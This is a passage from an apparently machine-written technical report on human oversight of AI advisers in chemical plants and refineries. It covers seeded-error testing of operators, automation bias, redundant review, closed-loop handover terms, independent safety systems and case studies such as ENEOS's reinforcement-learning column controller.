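A single miss raises these numbers considerably, because the site then has to add the probability of exactly one miss, n × p × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, to the left side of the first inequality.

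| Misses | Tests for a rate below 10% | Tests for a rate below 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 59 |
| 1 | 46 | 93 |

If reviewers miss one of 29 errors in a test, the site can be 95% confident only that the miss rate is below about 15%. If they miss one of 59, that limit drops to about 8%.

The site has to decide on the number of tests before it starts. Suppose it plans 29 tests but, after one miss, extends the run to 46 and passes the reviewers if they miss no more. Reviewers with a true miss rate of 10% would then pass about 7% of the time instead of 5%, because they get a second chance.

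The formula applies to real errors only if the seeded ones are equally hard to notice. If the seeded errors are easier, even 59 clean results are weak evidence that operators catch real ones. Every test must also have the same chance of a miss, which is unlikely when several people take part. Suppose one of ten operators misses half of all errors and the other nine miss none. With three tests each, all ten would still get a perfect score one time in eight. A good result for the group therefore doesn't show that every operator is reliable.

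Live tests accumulate slowly. In one example, Hunter and colleagues suggest seeding an error in about one message in 1,000. At that rate, an adviser that makes 144 recommendations in each of two daily shifts would produce about 26 tests a quarter, which is not quite enough for the simplest result in the table. An adviser that makes 20 per shift would produce three or four. Most plants would need a simulator to test even one kind of error properly.

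### Measures that may improve review

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) divides most attempts to reduce over-reliance into those that encourage people to weigh the evidence for themselves and those that help them understand how reliable the AI is. Both kinds have a mixed record.

**Judging before seeing the advice** is a cognitive forcing technique, which means it makes people think before they can accept an answer. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reports that, in single decisions, such techniques have reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations have. But it cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three such techniques failed to reduce bias from AI advice about the risk of violence by psychiatric patients.

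The newest evidence is also discouraging. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, asked 48 doctors and final-year medical students to classify 40 heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Half saw the AI's answer first. The others gave their own answer, then saw the AI's and could revise theirs. The researchers lowered the AI's accuracy over four blocks of ten sounds, from 90% to 60%, 50% and 0%.

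Participants' accuracy with the AI fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the last block, those who made their own judgement before seeing the AI's answer were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw its answer first. The accuracy of their initial judgements had not declined significantly, so they were abandoning correct answers after seeing the AI's advice. Their confidence in their own judgement fell faster than their trust in the AI. Only six of the 48 participants said without prompting that the system had become less reliable.

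A plant operator has more evidence than one recording, and an adviser is unlikely to start being wrong every time. The researchers also mismatched the sound and picture in the last block, which may have affected the results. Even so, a site shouldn't assume that asking operators to judge first will protect it. The first judgement is still worth recording because it shows what the operator would have done alone. When it differs greatly from the advice, the software could refer the case to an engineer instead of inviting the operator to defer to the advice.

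*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which people had to consider why an AI suggestion might be wrong. They relied on bad advice less than people who received ordinary explanations, but the most effective versions of this requirement were often frustrating or cumbersome to use. Kupfer and colleagues told one group that they were responsible for the decision, and these participants felt more responsible but did not check more than the control group. A useful review form would therefore require an answer to "Which reading would show that this is wrong?" and not merely ask the operator to accept responsibility.

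The main argument for making fewer and larger recommendations is that operators would have more time to check each one. *Who Does What?* notes that forcing techniques have sometimes made automation bias worse and contributed to "alert fatigue" among physicians, which is a reason not to attach a prompt to every small change. This support is indirect, so a site would have to test whether fewer recommendations lead to fewer misses.

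Larger moves are easier to check against the model's predictions. On the distillation column, a steam cut of 0.1 t/h changes the impurity by 10 ppm, less than the model's typical error of 15 ppm, so nobody can tell whether it worked as predicted. A cut of 0.5 t/h changes it by 50 ppm, which is easy to see. The larger cut also does more damage if the advice is wrong, so the site should combine only moves that it can reverse.

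Adding a second reviewer is attractive because two people who each detect 70% of faults independently would together detect 91% (Cymek, 2024, *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*). But Watson and Sides point out in *Check Mate* that high-hazard industries are confident in two-person checks despite a lack of evidence.

People may try less hard when they know that someone else is also checking. In *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), participants who checked an automated system in pairs and expected only a team score each found 25% fewer failures than people working alone. Together, the pairs did no better than one person. When participants expected individual feedback, they checked as much as people working alone, and the pairs found more failures.

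Seeing the first reviewer's result can have a similar effect. Cymek describes a simulated chemical quality check in which the second person checked much less after seeing a reliable partner's ratings, but not when the ratings were hidden. Pairs still found more defects than individuals in both versions. In *Independent versus collaborative double-checking for errors on a simulated rail control task*, McMullan, Aryal and colleagues (2025) tested 198 people and found that pairs identified misrouted trains more accurately when they checked independently than when they worked together.

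Adding a second reviewer is the best-supported measure here, provided the second reviewer doesn't see the first decision and both receive their own results. It uses twice the staff time, so a site would reserve it for changes that are hard to reverse. It also doesn't protect against a false reading that both reviewers see.

**Displays of uncertainty.** *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reports that cautious wording made people accept less AI advice without making their decisions more accurate. In one experiment, showing the AI's confidence also didn't improve decisions, because people struggled with the same cases as the AI. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) describes the benefits of confidence scores as inconsistent. A specific doubt, such as "last laboratory sample nine days old", is more useful to an operator because it suggests what to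 check.

Explanations can make people accept more advice without making them better at rejecting wrong advice, as happened in an experiment described in *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration*. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. The column's adviser should therefore show the two or three deciding readings, with a link to each, rather than a paragraph of reasoning that takes longer to check than the steam balance.

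**Periods of manual operation.** Evidence that unused skills fade is a good reason for manual practice, but it doesn't show that practice helps people catch wrong advice. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that regular independent judgements may preserve skill, though their experiment didn't test this. A site could give half its crews an hour of manual control each week and compare the two halves' results on seeded tests. It would need about 200 tests in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the miss rate from 20% to 10%, so several plants would probably have to pool their results.

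### A quarterly review of one adviser

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes real-time oversight of individual outputs from systemic oversight, which uses data collected over days or weeks to decide whether to change the AI system, the task or the organisation. A quarterly review is systemic oversight, and it needs someone with the authority to make those changes.

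In this invented example, the plant manager reviews the distillation column's adviser for July to September 2026. The adviser made 20 recommendations in each of 184 shifts, or 3,680 in total. Each of the four crews had two column operators and handled 920 recommendations. The operators also took 60 seeded tests in the simulator, mixed with 40 good recommendations.

| Result | Action |
|---|---|
| Operators approved 3,606 recommendations (98%). | None. The site has no target for this rate. |
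| The median review took 55 seconds for easy recommendations and 58 for hard ones. | Mark hard recommendations on the screen and state what makes them hard. |
| Operators opened the laboratory result for 9% of steam cuts. | Show the latest result beside the analyser reading. |
| The four crews rejected 30, 27, 15 and 2 recommendations. | Give all crews the same 20 past cases to judge separately. |
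| Engineers could check 50 of the 74 rejections and found 12 mistaken. Nine of these came from doubts about an analyser that was correct. | Compare the analyser with the laboratory twice a week. |
| The analyser read 15 ppm low for six days in August. Operators approved all 31 steam cuts in that time. | Retest stored product samples from those days. |
| Operators missed 6 of 20 instrument faults, 1 of 20 moves in the wrong direction and none of 20 conflicts with repair work. | Withhold steam cuts unless a recent laboratory result agrees with the analyser. |
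| Operators rejected 2 of the 40 good recommendations. | None. More than four would have led to a group debriefing. |

Operators missed the fault in 7 of the 60 seeded tests (about 12%), but the rate was much higher for instrument faults, at 6 of 20 (30%). With only 20 tests, the true rate for instrument faults could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 54%. The August records also suggest that these faults are the main problem. The operators trusted the analyser when it was wrong and sometimes doubted it when it was right, so telling them to be more sceptical wouldn't help. They need to see the laboratory result so they can check the analyser against it.

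The 20 tests on repair work produced no misses, but this shows only that the miss rate is probably below about 14%. The manager therefore schedules a new series of 29 conflicts for the next quarter, nine more than before.

The crew that rejected only two recommendations may be careless, or it may have worked more of the quiet nights. The manager therefore waits for the crew's answers to the 20 past cases before deciding whether it needs training.

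From October, the software withholds any steam cut unless a laboratory sample from the past two days agrees with the analyser to within 10 ppm. The manager also sets the terms of the next test in advance. The operators will review 46 new instrument faults, about six each, and pass if they miss no more than one of the 46. If they pass, the site can count their review as a safeguard against these faults, with a miss rate below 10%. If they fail, the automatic check stays, and the site's hazard study does not count operator approval as a safeguard against false analyser readings.

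## Handing a task to closed-loop control by decision

If reviewers still miss errors after a site has given them better screens and more time, the site can stop using the AI adviser or let it act alone within tested limits. For some tasks, this closed-loop control can be safer than human approval in name only, provided someone openly decides to use it and prepares the plant for it.

### The argument over approving each change

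The strongest argument against requiring approval is that reviewers often don't have time to review the changes. PTQ's *Q4 2025 Issue* (2025) describes a refinery optimiser that can update its targets every two to five minutes, which is too often for an operator to check each change properly. The site might still count the operator's approval as a safeguard. By contrast, a software limit applies to every change, and engineers can test it by sending it bad commands.

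Suppose 70% of an adviser's errors would break a written limit, and an automatic check stops all of those. A reviewer who has time for only 40 of 144 recommendations, and catches 60% of the errors in those 40, would stop about 17% of all errors on their own. Adding this reviewer to the automatic check would raise the share stopped from 70% to about 75%. A reviewer with time for all 144 would raise it to 88%.

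The argument for keeping approval is that a reviewer can catch errors that no written limit covers, which may include the most harmful ones. A crew may know that a standby pump is in pieces or that a stirrer has started to vibrate, even if no sensor reports it. Limits cover only hazards that someone foresaw, and the building managers who worked with Luo and colleagues struggled to list all their limits in advance. A load limit would not have kept the Ohio power lines from touching trees in 2003, but the control-room operators didn't know about the trees either. Approval protects against an unwritten hazard only if the reviewer knows about it and has time to think of it.

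Rosenthal (2026), in *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark*, tested an automatic check on a simulated distillation column. A language model chose new purity targets every five minutes. Before each target took effect, the check ran a copy of the simulated plant 30 minutes ahead and compared the result with nine limits. If the result broke any of them, the check blocked the target and kept the last one it had accepted.

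After a 20% rise in feed, the check blocked none of the language model's 120 proposals at the column's normal operating point, 23 of 120 at a second point, and 25 of 120 at a third. At the second point, it cut the worst accumulated deviation from target from 11.5 to 0.77. A conventional model predictive controller had a deviation of about 0.38, so the check reduced large deviations but did not make the language model a good controller.

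The check also had weaknesses. In a larger set of tests, 534 of its 590 interventions came when the target purity was exactly on a safety limit, and it could make a well-behaved operating point unusable. It missed the start of some failures because it judged each proposal separately. A check on a real plant would probably miss more, because no site has an exact copy of its plant to test against, as Rosenthal's check did in simulation.

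Without the check, the language model did better than the conventional controller at reaching some targets far from normal conditions, but it had about ten times the conventional controller's accumulated deviation when the task was to hold the column steady against disturbances. CISA advises sites to consider whether an established technology would meet their needs before they choose AI.

Closed-loop control suits frequent, small, reversible changes in a process whose hazards engineers understand and can measure. Human approval is better for changes that are rare enough to check, could do serious harm and depend on facts missing from the data. If changes come too fast to check and nobody can set reliable limits, the site shouldn't use AI for the task, with or without human approval.

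### Google's eight safeguards

Google's operators found that the AI's cooling advice took too much effort to carry out by hand. Gamble and Gao list eight safeguards in the system that Google built afterward.

Three of the safeguards apply before a command takes effect. The software estimates its confidence in each possible action and discards those with low confidence. It then checks the best actions against operator-defined limits, and the data centre's control system checks them again against a separate set. The cloud software and the site also stay in constant communication, which should let the site detect a lost connection quickly.

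The other five apply while the AI is in control. Software continuously monitors the system for broken limits and, if it finds one, automatically switches to a neutral state. The transfer is smooth, so the equipment doesn't change speed suddenly. Conventional rules can run the cooling whenever the AI is off, and operators can override the AI at any time.

These safeguards protect against different faults. The second check could stop a command that the first wrongly allowed, but both could pass a bad command if they relied on the same faulty thermometer. Confidence estimates can also mislead, as when Dake and colleagues' 20 networks made nearly identical predictions but still led to poor setpoints. The backup rules matter because an operator can safely switch off the AI only if something else can run the plant. A site that has let its old controller go out of date may not be able to switch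 off the AI safely.

Google also accepted smaller savings to keep the AI within a narrow operating range, which it planned to widen as the technology matured. A plant that widens the range in stages should review each widening as a new decision, because experience within the old range is weak evidence about conditions outside it. Gamble and Gao don't report how often any of the safeguards had to act.

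### Keeping the safety system independent

A plant that could explode or release toxic gas also needs a safety instrumented system (SIS) that works even if the AI and the basic controls both fail. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, says a site should not claim that an ordinary control system fails dangerously less often than once every 100,000 hours, or about 11 years.

Suppose an AI-controlled reactor has dangerous control failures at that rate, and its SIS fails to respond to one in 100 of them. Both would fail together about once in 1,100 years. If 10% of the control failures came from a temperature sensor that the SIS also uses, the SIS would miss all of those, and the reactor would be unprotected about once in 105 years, or about 11 times as often.

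A shared power supply or maintenance error can have the same effect. The 61508 Association (2017) says that IEC 61511 normally separates the SIS from basic control partly to reduce such common failures. The SIS should therefore not take its trip limits from the AI, use values the AI has estimated, or depend on the AI's server running.

A human approver is no substitute for a safety instrumented system. The UK Health and Safety Executive typically assumes that operators fail to take the correct safety action one time in ten, and accepts one in 100 only where a site has taken exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training. These figures are for operators responding to a hazard, so they don't show how often a reviewer would miss a bad recommendation.

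### Four years of closed-loop control at ENEOS Materials

The best-documented chemical case is a distillation column in Yokkaichi, Japan, that purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. ENEOS Materials runs it with a reinforcement-learning controller from Yokogawa. According to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, operators had been adjusting two valves by hand about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady and use as much waste heat as possible. ENEOS chose this task because conventional controllers had not solved it, and kept the ones that worked well.

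Yokogawa (2022) describes how the companies trained the controller on a plant simulator and compared its behaviour with past operating data, including how it would have responded to earlier problems. They then checked it on live data and asked experienced operators whether they were satisfied with its instructions. For six months, operators reviewed its recommendations and entered the valve settings they accepted. If it made one recommendation every 15 minutes, they would have seen about 17,500. In their accounts, the companies don't report how many recommendations the operators rejected.

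The AI then controlled the valves directly for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022, with no manual takeover and no product outside specification. The existing alarms and interlocks stayed active, and staff had a plan in case the AI malfunctioned. Yokogawa (2023) reports that the controller worked for almost a year, while outdoor temperatures varied by about 40 °C, and used 40% less steam than manual control. By 2026, according to Control Global, the controller had run for more than four years without problems related to the model.

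If problems occurred at random at a constant rate, 35 days without one would show with 95% confidence only that they came less often than once every 12 days. Four years without one would show that they came less often than about once every 16 months. A four-year record is good evidence that the controller suits its task, but it is far too short to justify removing the safety systems. Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS, said that "the AI model was never the only safety barrier". The figures come from ENEOS and from Yokogawa, which sells the controller and sponsored Control Global's coverage.

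In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant's team recalls that operators phoned several times during the 35 days to ask whether they could stop the AI. They were nervous because it moved the valves in ways they had not thought of. They were able to stop it, but some were apparently unsure whether they were allowed to. A site should tell its operators in writing that they may stop the AI without asking.

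The accounts also differ on which model produced this record. Yokogawa's 2023 announcement says the same model could stay in use after the plant was modified during a maintenance shutdown, but its later account says a new version started in April 2022, after such a shutdown. They may be describing different shutdowns. Any permission to act alone should name the model version it covers, because results from one version may not apply to the next.

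### Closed-loop systems in refineries and a gas plant

Reports on other closed-loop systems give less detail. Yokogawa (2025) describes several AI controllers at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, which the companies introduced in three phases and were still evaluating. PTQ (2025) published an article by employees of Imubit and its customer Big West Oil, which runs a small refinery in Utah. Buenemann (2025) describes other Imubit customers without naming them, and PTQ's *Catalysis 2026 Issue* (2026) covers Imubit's control of catalytic crackers.

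| Process | Reported result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Removing acid gas at Fadhili | 10–15% less steam and amine (the liquid that absorbs the gas) | Yokogawa |
| Big West's debutaniser, a distillation column | 2% more throughput | PTQ |
| Big West's diesel stripper | Margin above the flash-point limit cut by 4–5 °F | PTQ |
| A petroleum coke kiln | 15–20% less natural gas per ton | Buenemann |
| Catalytic crackers | About $0.25 more margin per barrel | PTQ |

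None of these reports states how long the results lasted, and each comes at least partly from the supplier. Honeywell describes its work with Borouge on Experion Cognition as a proof of concept, and Borouge was still assessing whether to extend it.

A later change in the plant can reduce the benefit of closed-loop control. Buenemann, in *Closed-loop control on a refinery debutanizer, FCC riser and diesel stripper*, describes an AI controller that was improving a catalytic cracker's yield when changes at another unit altered the cracker's feed. The improvement slowed, and the team retrained the model on the new feed. A site that lets an AI system act alone should therefore specify which feeds and operating conditions the permission covers.

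Big West's operators practise by responding to simulated upsets, such as a loss of cooling, on an offline copy of the AI's process model. This training is cheap and specific to their plant. But if the model gets the effect of a cooling failure wrong, the operators will learn the same mistake, so they also need practice on the real unit or on a separate simulator.

### Deciding whether to hand over control

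Closing the loop is a formal change, so the site can settle the terms in its management of change procedure:

- **Trial evidence:** how the AI performed in advisory mode, which rejections proved right, and whether the limits and fallback worked when engineers tested them.
- **Permitted moves:** which variables the AI may change, how far and how fast.
- **Return conditions:** what ends AI control, and which settings the plant then uses.
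- **Manual practice:** how often each crew runs the process without the AI.
- **Approver:** a named manager who can refuse, and whose bonus doesn't depend on the savings.
- **Expiry date:** when the permission ends unless the approver renews it.

Engineers should set the limits as if nobody will be watching, because an operator dealing with an alarm on another unit may not notice a bad move.

### A cooling-water loop

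In this invented example, a cooling tower supplies water to a site's product coolers. An AI system adjusts the water's target temperature, normally 24 °C, to save fan power. It recommends a new target every ten minutes, or 72 times a shift, so spending three minutes checking each one would take 3.6 hours of the shift.

During an eight-week trial in October and November 2026, the AI made about 8,000 recommendations. Engineers examined a random sample of 300 and found no errors. They can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of the AI's recommendations under those conditions are wrong, but 1% would still be more than one a day. The site therefore has to make sure that a wrong move does no harm.

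The engineers allow targets between 22 and 27 °C, a range in which all the coolers work properly, and changes of at most 0.2 °C every ten minutes. Even if the AI raised the target by the full 0.2 °C every time, the target would take two and a half hours to rise from 24 to 27 °C, where the limit would stop it.

The basic controller takes over and gradually returns the water to 24 °C if two thermometers differ by more than 1 °C, if no valid command arrives for 15 minutes, or if the weather is outside the range seen in the trial. The operator can also trigger this takeover with one button. Before the handover, engineers test each condition by disconnecting the network and supplying false readings.

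Operators rejected 40 recommendations during the trial. Engineers found that five of the rejections were right, all because a fan was out for repair. They added fan outages to the return conditions, and the software now detects an outage from the fan's isolation switch.

The plant manager approves closed-loop control only until 31 March 2027, because the trial didn't include warm weather. If nobody renews the permission, the target returns to a fixed 24 °C. The plant won't go back to advisory mode, because operators would have 72 recommendations a shift to approve and would probably soon stop checking them. Each of the four crews will run one shift a month without the AI, which gives up about 7% of the savings.

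### A reactor-temperature loop

The same site has a reactor with an operating range of 160 to 172 °C and an independent SIS that shuts it down at 178 °C. A conventional controller holds the temperature at its target, and an AI system recommends a new target about four times a shift. Operators need 15 minutes to review each recommendation, or about an hour per shift, which they can manage.

Fresh catalyst can make the reaction release heat faster than the AI's model predicts. No online instrument measures the catalyst's activity, but the operators know when they have added a new batch. In a six-month trial, they rejected 30 of about 1,460 recommendations. Engineers found that 12 of those rejections were right, and nine of the 12 involved fresh catalyst.

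Engineers could turn the catalyst problem into a rule that stops the AI for two days after each new batch. But the other three rejections each had a different cause that nobody had thought to include: a partly blocked coolant filter, an unusual delivery of feed, and a stirrer that a field operator had heard vibrating. The next unexpected problem could well have another cause.

A wrong target could also do much more harm in the reactor than in the cooling tower. The SIS should stop the reaction before it runs out of control, but each shutdown would lose a day's production, and the SIS itself could fail. Allowing the AI to lower the temperature but not raise it wouldn't solve the problem, because unreacted feed can build up in a reactor that is too cold and then react all at once.

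The manager keeps the reactor in advisory mode because closing the loop would save about an hour of an operator's time per shift but remove a review that stopped 12 bad targets in six months. The operators will keep taking seeded tests. If they start to miss errors and better screens or training don't help, the manager will withdraw the AI's advice and leave the conventional controller at a target that engineers have approved.
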